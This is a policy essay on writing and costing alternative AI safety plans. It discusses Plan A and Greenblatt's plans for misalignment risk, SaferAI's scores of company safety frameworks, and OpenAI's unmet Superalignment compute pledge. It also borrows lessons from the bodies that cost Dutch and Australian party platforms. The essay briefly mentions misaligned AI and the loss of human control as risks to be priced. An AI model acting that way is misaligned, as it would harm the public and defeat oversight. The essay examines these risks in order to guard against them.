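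Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and hurt industry and financial markets, but they don't add up these losses. They propose building up to the agreement in stages and expect it to last until researchers have a long record of solving safety problems, which could take decades. An executive council would be in charge, with the United States and China as its first members.

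Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, took another approach in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), writing a different plan for each level of political will. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement and about ten years to work on safety. In Plan B, the US government helps American companies gain a lead that they can use to work on safety. In Plan C, the leading company uses much of its existing lead for safety work without such help. In Plan D, only 10 to 30 concerned people inside the company are working seriously on the problem, with about 3% of its computing power.

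That last figure is closer to a budget line than most of what the others ask for. A chief executive can refuse to discuss a treaty with China because companies do not sign treaties, but has no similar reason to refuse to discuss 3% of the company's own computers.

| Plan | Addressed to | Costs | Dates | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The US and Chinese governments | Compliance hardware in dollars, delay in years | Year by year to 2040 | A future US president and China's leader |
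| Scher and colleagues' draft | A coalition led by the US and China | Losses listed but not totalled | Stages, with no calendar | An executive council |
| Greenblatt's graded plans | Governments, companies or a few employees, depending on political will | Mainly time and computing power | Durations, with no calendar | Changes with each plan |
| Google DeepMind's paper | Researchers and developers | No budget | None | None named |

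None of the four is an alternative safety plan in the full sense. Nobody wrote them for a particular release, and a company's successor would have to work out which parts it controlled before accepting them measure by measure.

### Plan A as a floor for its rivals

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, offers a modest defence of publishing it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he calls the plan a floor for judging other proposals. He says that when a politician proposes banning data centres, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, readers should ask where that would lead and demand something better if the result would be worse than Plan A. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change comes in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

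This is close to the purpose of a shadow budget. Because a rival can publish a better plan, the author has some of the discipline that responsibility would otherwise provide. But this works only if readers can compare the plans. Costing could distinguish between the two Irish energy credits, but a ban on new data centres and a treaty with China differ in almost every way, and few of their costs are in the same units.

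Carrying on as before is also a rival plan, and it needs no author. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he does not believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The blogger TheZvi (2026) thinks Lee is wrong, but accepts in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan. Such a reader has no reason to support it just because nobody has offered a better one. An author can partly meet this objection by choosing measures that are worth having even if the author is wrong about the danger. One criterion in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is that a measure must be cheap or clearly useful even if AI never automates AI research.

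Other critics accept the premise but object to the plan. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, a critique on GreaterWrong, argues that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between the United States and China. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents threaten and shout until they reach a bargain. The critic doubts that either country would expose its economy to destruction by the other without first agreeing on how to settle such disputes.

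One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to impose. The reply said that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present, and that the group would gladly adopt a better design if somebody proposed one. That is reasonable for a think tank, but a party about to take office could not leave such a gap for its critics to fill. The group will not have to carry out its plan, and the gaps in the plan reflect that. Its list of unfinished work, *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, includes reforms of the US government that range from easier technical hiring to constitutional amendments.

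The same critic doubts that China would want the deal. Plan A assumes that China will fear falling behind, but the critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, robots and electricity, among other things. The author conceded that the argument for China joining would be much weaker if it caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

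The exchange about privacy was more productive. The critic read Plan A as guaranteeing that users' conversations would not be stored, but only for 100,000 chips' worth of computing worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion chips' worth without that protection. The critic expected governments to keep the monitoring and drop the privacy rules. The author argued that surveillance would be worse under most other plans, then added that Plan A would still work if it allowed much more private use and dropped its ban on releasing new advanced models for anyone to download.

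That concession matters to anyone who has to answer a plan line by line. If the ban is optional, a successor could reject it and accept the rest of the plan, but readers learned that it was optional only from a comment under a critique. There is also a danger that a successor accepts the powers and rejects the safeguards, much as Malaysia's new government cut the tax without bringing in the new taxes. An author can guard against that by marking which measures depend on each other.

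Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to improve Plan A, called it an optimistic forecast and said that readers could not easily tell its recommendations from details included for realism. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, pointed to a supplement that separates the two. A successor with sixty days to reply would need that separation in the plan itself.

Nate Soares, who runs the institute where Scher works, doubts that Plan A would succeed as written, because people working with AI on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. Greenblatt is more hopeful and expects even a partial or badly run version to help. They disagree about how hard the safety problem is, and no costing could resolve that disagreement.

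Plan A's contributors have a record of predicting what AI will be able to do. AI 2027, the group's earlier forecast, anticipated the rise of AI coding agents in early 2026, and TheZvi notes that Greenblatt came second of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. It is unclear from this record whether they can also estimate how many engineers a test will occupy at OpenAI, and outsiders rarely have the company data to do so.

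### A public body

A public body could write plans for every large developer and keep doing so after a company's leaders left. Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States already examine some models before release. Their staff do not depend on developers for pay, and they can consider harms to people who are neither customers nor shareholders of those companies.

Public authors often know less than the company does. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise on advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up. CNAS (2025) also found that the companies lacked national security expertise, which a public author could contribute.

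Where testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes a public body's plan can retaliate by offering less access next time. A new government can also change the body's purpose. In 2025, the British and American AI safety institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names as their governments changed priorities. An institute that expects either problem may write a cautious plan that contains nothing the company would object to. A company may also mistake any plan from the state for a draft regulation and respond through its lawyers.

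The body that writes a plan should not also check its costs, just as Sinn Féin should not audit its own budget. The state would not escape the missing-responsibility objection by taking over AI development, either. In the government-run project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, Congress would give an expert board the power to block the training of new models. The state would then be responsible for its own safety plan, but it would also be in management's position, so somebody else would have to write the alternative.

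### Dividing the authorship

No single author combines inside knowledge, independence and a reason to be realistic, so it makes sense to divide the work. An outside organisation, which the company cannot dismiss, could sign the plan and hire former safety staff who know how long safety work takes. Current employees could supply figures under the written permission described above, through a director who checks that the figures reveal nothing dangerous or commercially secret.

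Former staff can face pressure too. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. An organisation that hires former staff should check what they have signed before relying on them for a costing.

Even with former staff on the team, the signatory would often have to guess at costs. Publishing a wide range for those costs, and naming the person at the company who could narrow it, would be better than leaving them out. If the company then rejects a measure as too expensive, it will have to give its own figure.

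## Writing safety measures as lines that can be costed

A company can respond to a proposed measure with its own cost estimate only if both sides are pricing the same thing. "We will strengthen our safety testing" is too vague for this, because one reader may picture two more engineers and another a month's delay. An alternative safety plan therefore needs to write each measure as a budget line with six parts: the action, the trigger that starts it, the person responsible, the deadline, the evidence of completion, and the cost.

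The cost comes last because it depends on the other five. Running a test once before a release is far cheaper than running it after every update, and a test that has to finish in a week may need more staff than one that can take a month.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

An alternative plan will usually start from the developer's own safety framework, and most frameworks contain little that can be priced. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote it at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

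The 65 criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted into four groups with equal weight. Each criterion received a score from 0%, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100%. A firm promise scored higher than the same promise with "may" in it. One researcher scored three of the groups and a second scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

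| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
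| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The twelve companies' median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard, so low scores were unsurprising in a young industry. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall was avoidable.

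The vague wording affected nearly every part of a budget line. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not say clearly who would make the final decision, which leaves no definite action to price and no one to ask about it. Triggers were just as weak. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Several judged their own risk relative to competitors', so a careless rival could change the point at which a measure took effect. Many also promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

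xAI's framework shows why a company might prefer vague wording. The draft had specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. Companies also have a more respectable reason for vagueness, which is that nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do.

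These scores measure what companies wrote and are weak evidence of what they did. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Another company may do more than it has promised. Scoring only written commitments also explains why Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, although a broader rating by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that came first.

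### One clause rewritten

Stelling and colleagues quote "may be updated if deemed necessary", a clause from Google DeepMind's framework, as an example of discretionary wording. The clause permits an update but does not require one, and leaves open who would decide whether it is necessary. Here is one way to rewrite the clause, using invented numbers, for the safeguards on a model that customers already use.

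| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Repeat the misuse tests on the released model, and repair or replace any safeguard that fails |
| Trigger | A tester or user demonstrates a method that gets past a safeguard in more than 5% of attempts |
| Owner | The head of safeguards, by name |
| Deadline | Test results within 14 days of the demonstration, and a repair within 30 |
| Evidence | A dated report with the method's success rate before and after the repair |
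| Cost | $0.8m each time: six engineers for a month ($0.5m) and 100,000 hours of chip time at $3 an hour ($0.3m). If the first repair fails, $1.6m |

A critic may think 5% is too high or 30 days too slow. A successor can answer either objection by proposing another number, which is hard to do with a phrase like "if deemed necessary". Numbers can also encourage a company to do the minimum, for example by ignoring a method that works 4.9% of the time. The author can reduce that risk by adding a second trigger, such as a fixed date for the next test.

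The line for an if-then commitment gives a cost per occasion, which the author has to convert into a cost per year for the budget. If the author expects three such demonstrations a year, the line costs $2.4m, or $4.8m if every first repair fails. For a rare and expensive trigger, the author should give the full cost as well as the average. A 5% chance of having to withdraw a model at a cost of $400m averages out at $20m, but a company that set aside only $20m could not afford the withdrawal.

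### What counts as a cost

The cost of a safety measure is counted from a baseline, which is what the developer already plans to do. If a developer already intends to test for two weeks, the cost of a five-week testing plan covers only the three extra weeks. Outside authors should state the baseline they assumed.

Five kinds of cost can follow from a measure:

- **Cash** pays for outside testers, equipment and security work.
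- **Staff** may be new employees, or existing ones who stop doing something else.
- **Computing power** is chip time for tests, safety research and monitoring.
- **Delay** postpones the revenue from a new model.
- **Lost performance** makes the model less useful, for example because a filter slows it down or blocks harmless requests.

Computing power is the hardest of these to price, because a company may already have paid for it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts for computing power as non-cancelable. They include deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic pays a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. If Anthropic moved some of those chips to safety tests, its accounts would show no new spending.

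The chips could still have been used for something else. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal work, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes both points and builds an economic model on them. The company in the model starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable AI, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers, so any increase for safety has to come from one of the other two.

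Taking computing power from research slows the work less than one might expect. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its computing power, so halving research's share of computing power slows the work by about 29%. Cutting the share from 50% to 45% would slow it by about 5%. Over Gan's 18-month scenario, the delay would be about two and a half weeks, because the total stock of chips keeps growing.

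Gan, an economist, finds that the cheaper source of computing power depends mainly on what happens to the research chips once the research is finished. If they can all go to customers at once, any delay to the research is expensive, and it is usually better to take the computing power from customers. But according to its 2026 accounts, one developer spent at least 73% of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers. With that much already in research, Gan calculates that research is the cheaper source. This result depends on assumed values, so an author could not simply copy it into a plan, but it shows that the cost of a measure can change with the project or product the chips are taken from.

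*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a company's computing power in which 7% is idle. Safety tests that could run on idle chips would cost almost nothing. Another 4% goes to programs that screen conversations for misuse. Screening costs continue for as long as the model is on sale, so a plan that priced only the work before release would miss them.

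### The formula and an invented example

These costs fit into one formula:

**Cost = direct spending + value of diverted computing power + margin lost through delay**

Direct spending covers cash and staff. The margin is revenue minus the cost of serving the customers who provide it. Lost performance goes into the last term if it reduces sales, or into the second if it uses more chip time. Each term should have a low and a high estimate, because a single figure would overstate what the author knows.

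A hypothetical company spends $16 billion a year on research, including $10 billion on computing power. An alternative safety plan would reserve 5% of that computing power for safety work for six months, delay the next model by four weeks, and employ forty more safety staff for a year at $1 million each. The company expects the new model to add $300 million in revenue every four weeks, at a 50% margin.

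| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted computing power | 5% × $10bn × ½ year | $250m |
| Four-week delay | $300m × 50% | $150m |
| Staff | 40 × $1m | $40m |
| **Lower total** | | **$440m** |
| Customers who do not come back | 10% × $300m × 13 four-week periods × 50% | $195m |
| **Higher total** | | **$635m** |

The lower total, 2.75% of the research budget, applies if sales reach their expected level as soon as the model comes out. The higher total, about 4%, applies if the delay also costs the company 10% of the new model's revenue for a year, perhaps because some customers sign up with a competitor in the meantime.

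The $300 million has to be revenue that the company would not earn without the new model. Using the company's whole revenue would be a serious mistake. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $5 billion every four weeks. Customers using the existing models would keep paying most of that during a four-week delay.

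An author also has to avoid counting the same loss twice. Diverting chips from research may delay a later model, as in Gan's scenario. The plan can charge for the chips or for the sales lost through that delay, but not both, because they are two ways of valuing the same loss. The invented plan avoids this problem only if its four-week delay has another cause, such as the time outside testers need.

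### Which assumption matters most

Diverted computing power makes up 57% of the lower total. The author chose the 5% share and the half-year, so only the value of the chip time is uncertain. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the lower total falls to $190 million. If customers were waiting for them, the loss could be higher than the $250 million the company paid.

The number of customers who never come back matters more. Each 10% of the new model's revenue that the company loses for a year adds $195 million, which is more than the delay costs. A lasting loss of about 23% would exceed all the other costs combined. The plan's author can't choose this percentage and is unlikely to know it. It depends partly on what competitors release during the four weeks. The company may have records of what happened after earlier delays, so the author should ask for them.

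An operating margin, such as the adjusted 11% that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter, would understate the cost of a delay because it deducts research, salaries and other costs that continue during the delay. If the company has to pay for its chips whether or not customers use them, it saves even less when it loses a sale, so the margin to use is higher. At an 80% margin, the four-week delay would cost $240 million instead of $150 million.

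Critics and managers can make the same total look small or large by choosing what to compare it with. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese summary of its filing, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). The invented plan's $440 million is under 3% of a research budget but would be 45% of a quarterly profit that size. The plan would reduce that profit by only $190 million, or about a fifth, because the other $250 million is diverted computing power, not new spending. A plan should state the dollars first and show how much of the total is new spending.

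### Benefits that nobody can price

The formula has no term for benefits, and for most safety measures nobody could give an honest estimate of them. For example, the main benefit of testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened.

The author can instead calculate how much a measure would have to achieve to be worth its cost. Suppose the invented plan is meant to prevent a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage. At $440 million, the plan would break even if it lowered the chance of the attack by 0.44 percentage points. At $635 million, the reduction would have to be about 0.64 points. Readers can then judge whether four weeks of outside testing could plausibly lower the chance that much, without first agreeing on how likely the attack is.

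This works less well for the loss of human control over AI, because people who think it could end in extinction will not accept any dollar figure for the damage. It also doesn't show who benefits. Most of the $100 billion would fall on people outside the company, so a measure could be well worth its cost to the public and still lose money for shareholders. A new chief executive could calculate correctly and reject it as too expensive.

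In Gan's results, the benefit of a safety policy depends heavily on the assumed starting risk. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, reducing services to customers to allow extra safety research lowers it to 51%, a benefit of 24 percentage points. If the starting probability is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%, a benefit of 11 points. Gan presents both benefits as consequences of assumed risks, not as estimates of the real ones.

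It is better to describe the benefit in countable units, such as days of expert testing, the number of attack methods tried, or the share of an AI agent's actions that a monitor checks. The author should write "not priced" beside them, because a finance department may read an empty column as zero.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's promise of July 2023 is the best-known attempt to give safety research a fixed share of a developer's computing power. The company was starting a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people intend.)

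OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of its pledge of computing power, or "compute". At the top, OpenAI says it is starting the team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledges the same 20% "over the next four years" to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment. It calls the new team its main research bet but expects "many teams" to contribute. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

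Ten months later, Sutskever and Leike had both resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its computing power through the company's normal budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

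Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. The team still published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

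A later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, quantified the shortfall. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest chips. Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised share could have been worth more than $1 billion. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

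Most of these sources are anonymous, some may have spoken to both publications, and former members of a disbanded team have reason to be angry. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but it disputes the researchers' belief that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. In 2024 it said it was still honouring the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company. Even so, both accounts describe a share far below 20%.

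The wording made it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the fourth. On that last reading, a team with 1% or 2% in 2024 was on schedule, and most of the compute would have come due in the year to July 2027, three years after the team ceased to exist.

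Gan's model gives a reason to consider when computing power is used for safety work, as well as how much is used. Safety knowledge that arrives early reduces the danger for longer, so the same computing power is generally worth more at the start of a risky period than at the end. A promise that lets the company postpone most of the work is therefore worth less, even if the company eventually provides all the computing time it promised.

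The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount in July 2023, while the company kept growing. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power has roughly tripled each year. If its stock of chips had grown at the same rate, the pledged 20% would have been under 7% of the total a year later and a little over 2% after two years. Newspaper readers who remembered the pledge as "20% of its computing power" would have expected far more.

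| Part of a budget line | What the pledge left open |
|---|---|
| Action | Whether the computing power was for the new team or for any team's safety work |
| Trigger | When the first allocation would start |
| Owner | Which executive had to release the chips |
| Deadline | How much was due in each of the four years |
| Evidence | How to count old chips against new ones, and who would see the totals |
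| Cost | How much 20% was in chips or dollars, and whether chips on order counted |

OpenAI could have written a line that answered these questions. It could, for example, have promised the Superalignment team 5% of the computing power it held on 5 July 2023, every quarter for four years starting that October, on chips no older than the company's average. The chief technology officer would have been responsible for the line and published the total after each quarter. Anyone could then have seen a shortfall in January 2024, four months before the team broke up. OpenAI would also have had to price the pledge before announcing it, and Murati's reported objection might have come up in time to change the number.

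Companies could feasibly have collected the evidence. In the fuller web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) ask each company to log all its work in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Each entry would record details such as the chip type, user and purpose. The company would weight the hours by chip type, so that it could not meet a promise with its slowest chips.

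### What developers spend on safety

Developers have published very little about what they spend on safety. The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which proposed in September 2026 that AI companies report how they allocate computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

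That is 6% of research, not of everything Anthropic runs, and it covers a single week. Anthropic itself also decided what to count as safety work. The figure is still more useful than OpenAI's 20% to someone writing an alternative safety plan, because it has a date and a defined total. A plan for Anthropic could propose 11%, and its author would know roughly what the extra five points would be added to.

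Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, and 虎嗅网's summary of the company's securities filing puts spending on computing power and infrastructure at 48% of that, or about $7.8 billion. You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on them in the third quarter. If between half and three-quarters of the third-quarter amount went to research, and the July week was typical, safety work used roughly $300 million to $450 million worth of computing power that quarter. This rough estimate leaves out salaries, and neither spending total separates safety from other work.

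The same filing suggests that money is not what limits Anthropic's safety research. Mowshowitz calculates from it that the company had $131 billion on hand of the $141 billion it had raised. The invented plan's forty staff would cost very little compared with that sum. The plan's request for chips would meet more resistance, because every other team wants them too.

AIStockWire notes that OpenAI had no public filing of its own by mid-November 2026, although it had signed more contracts for computing power than any other buyer. So an outside author can't work out its safety spending in the same way.

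Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and others called for much more than 6%, with at least a third of AI research budgets going to safety and ethical use. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 6% is a share of computing power rather than of the whole budget, and "ethical use" could include a good deal that Anthropic left out.

A target like that would also tempt companies to relabel their work. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach a third without starting any new projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same difficulty in defining which work a slowdown should restrict. They would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, and they would ignore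 activities that use little computing power.

An alternative safety plan could adopt that rule for its reserved computing power. Work that could equally belong to a product team would not count towards the 5%, and the company would have to explain any exception. The company would still be classifying its own work, which is why Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to verify the totals.

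## Having the costs checked by someone independent

The costs in an alternative safety plan are estimates for measures the company hasn't adopted, so an auditor can't check them against records, as it could with the chip-hours the company spent on safety. The plan's author usually wants the measures to look affordable, while managers who dislike them have the opposite motive. An independent costing body, an organisation separate from both the author and the author's rivals, could estimate or check the costs and give readers a figure that neither side chose. Political parties have used such bodies since the 1980s.

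### Price checks for political parties

The CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, an independent, state-funded research institute, has costed Dutch parties' election plans since 1986. Parties take part voluntarily, and CPB applies the same method to all of them. It estimates each plan's effects on growth, jobs and household incomes as well as on the budget.

Under Australia's first, harsher system, which began in 1998, civil servants would cost the two main parties' policies in the last weeks before an election and publish every result automatically. The opposition had to send its requests through the prime minister's office, in a sealed envelope. Munro and Paun write in *Pre-election Policy Costing Mechanisms in Australia* that parties avoided using the system for fear of public embarrassment. In 2012 Australia created a Parliamentary Budget Office, with funding for 40 permanent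 staff, which costs draft policies in confidence. A party can find out that a policy is too expensive, change it and try again without its opponents knowing. Within a month after the election, the office publishes the cost of every party's commitments.

The OECD's *Review of election budgetary costings and impact assessment* reports that Canada's parliamentary budget office costs individual measures when a party asks, but does not assess a platform's wider social and economic effects. In Britain, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, works from the parties' public statements and checks whether their sums add up. Dubrow (2020) reports in *Costing and Analysis of Political Party Electoral Platforms (Manifestos)* that about twenty people worked on the institute's 2019 analysis, with a grant from a charitable foundation. The institute needs nobody's permission to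 examine a manifesto, and its staff can be blunter than officials. In 2017 one of them said that neither big party's manifesto "sets out an honest set of choices".

British ministers have asked the Treasury to cost the opposition's policies since the 1980s. Four months before the 2015 election, the Conservatives released Treasury figures suggesting that Labour had £21 billion of unfunded policies. Labour replied that Conservative politicians had supplied the assumptions about what its policies were, according to the Institute for Government's *Show me the money*. An AI company's finance department could likewise cost a critic's plan using the company's own assumptions about what the plan involves, and the result could be misleading even if the arithmetic was correct.

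### The Dutch round of 2021

In the Dutch election of March 2021, 37 parties stood. CPB invited the 13 that already had seats and ten accepted, according to CPB's *Charted Choices 2022-2025*. They submitted enough proposals for CPB to analyse close to 2,000 measures. CPB's director, Laura van Geest, and a colleague had explained the procedure some years earlier in The Irish Times' *The price of going Dutch on election manifestos*:

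1. CPB forecasts the economy and the budget for the next parliamentary term on the assumption that policy does not change. This forecast is the baseline.
2. Each party hands over a detailed list of measures. The average was about 250 when van Geest wrote and about 200 in 2021.
3. CPB strikes out anything a Dutch government could not do alone or in practice, such as changing European policy or halving the civil service overnight. It assumes that the party has a majority for the rest.
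4. CPB estimates what each measure would cost or raise, asks the ministries for help where it needs to, and discusses the results with the party.
5. CPB runs each party's whole package through its economic models.
6. The parties make a final check, and CPB publishes everyone's results together. In 2021 it did so on 1 March, about two weeks before the vote.

The process takes around three and a half months. When an early election in 2023 left less time, CPB ignored measures worth less than €200 million, double the earlier limit, and dropped its long-term indicators, according to its *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (2023).

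CPB costs the list of measures that a party submits, which may differ from the manifesto that voters read. To keep the parties comparable, CPB also assumes that they would all phase in their measures at the same gradual pace. The published results are very detailed, and the 2023 edition lists the measures behind the centre-right VVD's net spending cut of €9.7 billion relative to the 2028 baseline.

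An alternative safety plan might have a dozen lines instead of 200, so the fourth step would go faster. But the first step would take much longer, because a costing body for AI would have to reconstruct the developer's baseline from private release schedules and chip allocations.

### What costing changes

There is little evidence that costing improves plans, and most of it comes from people who run or use these services. Munro and Paun interviewed seven people by telephone. Parties and officials reported that scrutiny by Australia's budget office had made their policies more credible to the public. It was less clear whether the policies themselves had improved, since the office can estimate what a policy would cost but is not allowed to advise on whether it would work. The confidential service also did little to increase openness. In the weeks before the 2013 election, when the office had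 to publish its costings, the main opposition submitted no policies.

Belgian law requires every party in the federal parliament to submit three to five "priorities" for costing, 115 days before an election. After the first round, in 2019, parties told the OECD that the exercise had improved transparency and the quality of their proposals. A university study of Flemish parties in 2014 had found that most underestimated the cost of their programmes, and the parties' own assessment is weak evidence that they now make fewer mistakes.

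The Dutch experience is more relevant to a successor, because much of the benefit comes after the election. Van Geest and her colleague wrote that coalition talks go more easily when the partners' measures already have prices. CPB then costs the final agreement too, as it did with the Dutch environmental assessment agency (PBL) in *Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026). Edwin van de Haar, then CPB's executive secretary, argued that CPB also influences policy agendas and targets, though he was hardly a neutral judge. A new chief executive who wanted to accept half of an alternative safety plan would likewise need a price for each item and for the accepted half as a whole.

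### Four known failures

*Parties design policies to suit the model.* Van Geest and her colleague concede that parties favour measures that score well on CPB's indicators and avoid those that score badly. People writing safety plans would face a similar temptation. If the costing body counted only money and chips, they could make a plan look cheap by filling it with reports and committees and leaving out the delay that would allow more testing.

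*The model leaves things out.* CPB may exclude a novel idea because nobody has assessed a similar one and its savings are very uncertain. It also gives every party the same underlying growth trend. *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA*, in Wynia's Week, objects to this and argues that the trend should depend on the programme. Readers can easily mistake an omitted effect for an effect of zero. When Dutch members of parliament asked what a full capital gains tax would cost the budget, CPB answered that it had made no estimate, because it had worked from the coalition's own budget annex (the reply is in Officiële bekendmakingen).

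Nearly every AI safety measure is novel in this sense. Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau handles this problem well. When it lacks the data or tools to make its own estimate, it prints the party's figure and labels it "unvalidated".

*Readers take the figures too literally.* In the 2025 campaign Frans Timmermans, the leader of GroenLinks-PvdA, attacked the VVD on television, saying its programme would push 150,000 people into poverty by 2030 while his own would lift 170,000 out. Jaspers (2025) mocks politicians for treating such numbers as reality in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*. CPB had already warned in *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) that the direction and relative size of the differences between parties are more informative than the exact outcomes.

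*Some parties stay out.* Only eight of the 26 parties in the 2023 Dutch election had their plans costed, and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, which won, was not one of them. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) covers ten of the 27 parties on the ballot at the next election. Requiring parties to take part helps less than one might hope. Belgium's law makes parties submit their priorities but does not define a priority, and in 2019 one party submitted 3 measures and another 47.

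The AI developers whose figures most need checking would probably opt out of a voluntary scheme. Like the Institute for Fiscal Studies, anyone checking those figures would then have to rely on public information, in this case the companies' statements and securities filings, and accept a much wider margin of error.

### A fiscal hole in New Zealand

New Zealand had planned to set up a parliamentary costing office at some point after its 2020 election. In October 2026 its parties were still disputing each other's figures. The Spinoff's *'No one understands economics over there'* (2026) covers the dispute over the opposition Labour Party's plan, which Labour called "fully costed and fully funded".

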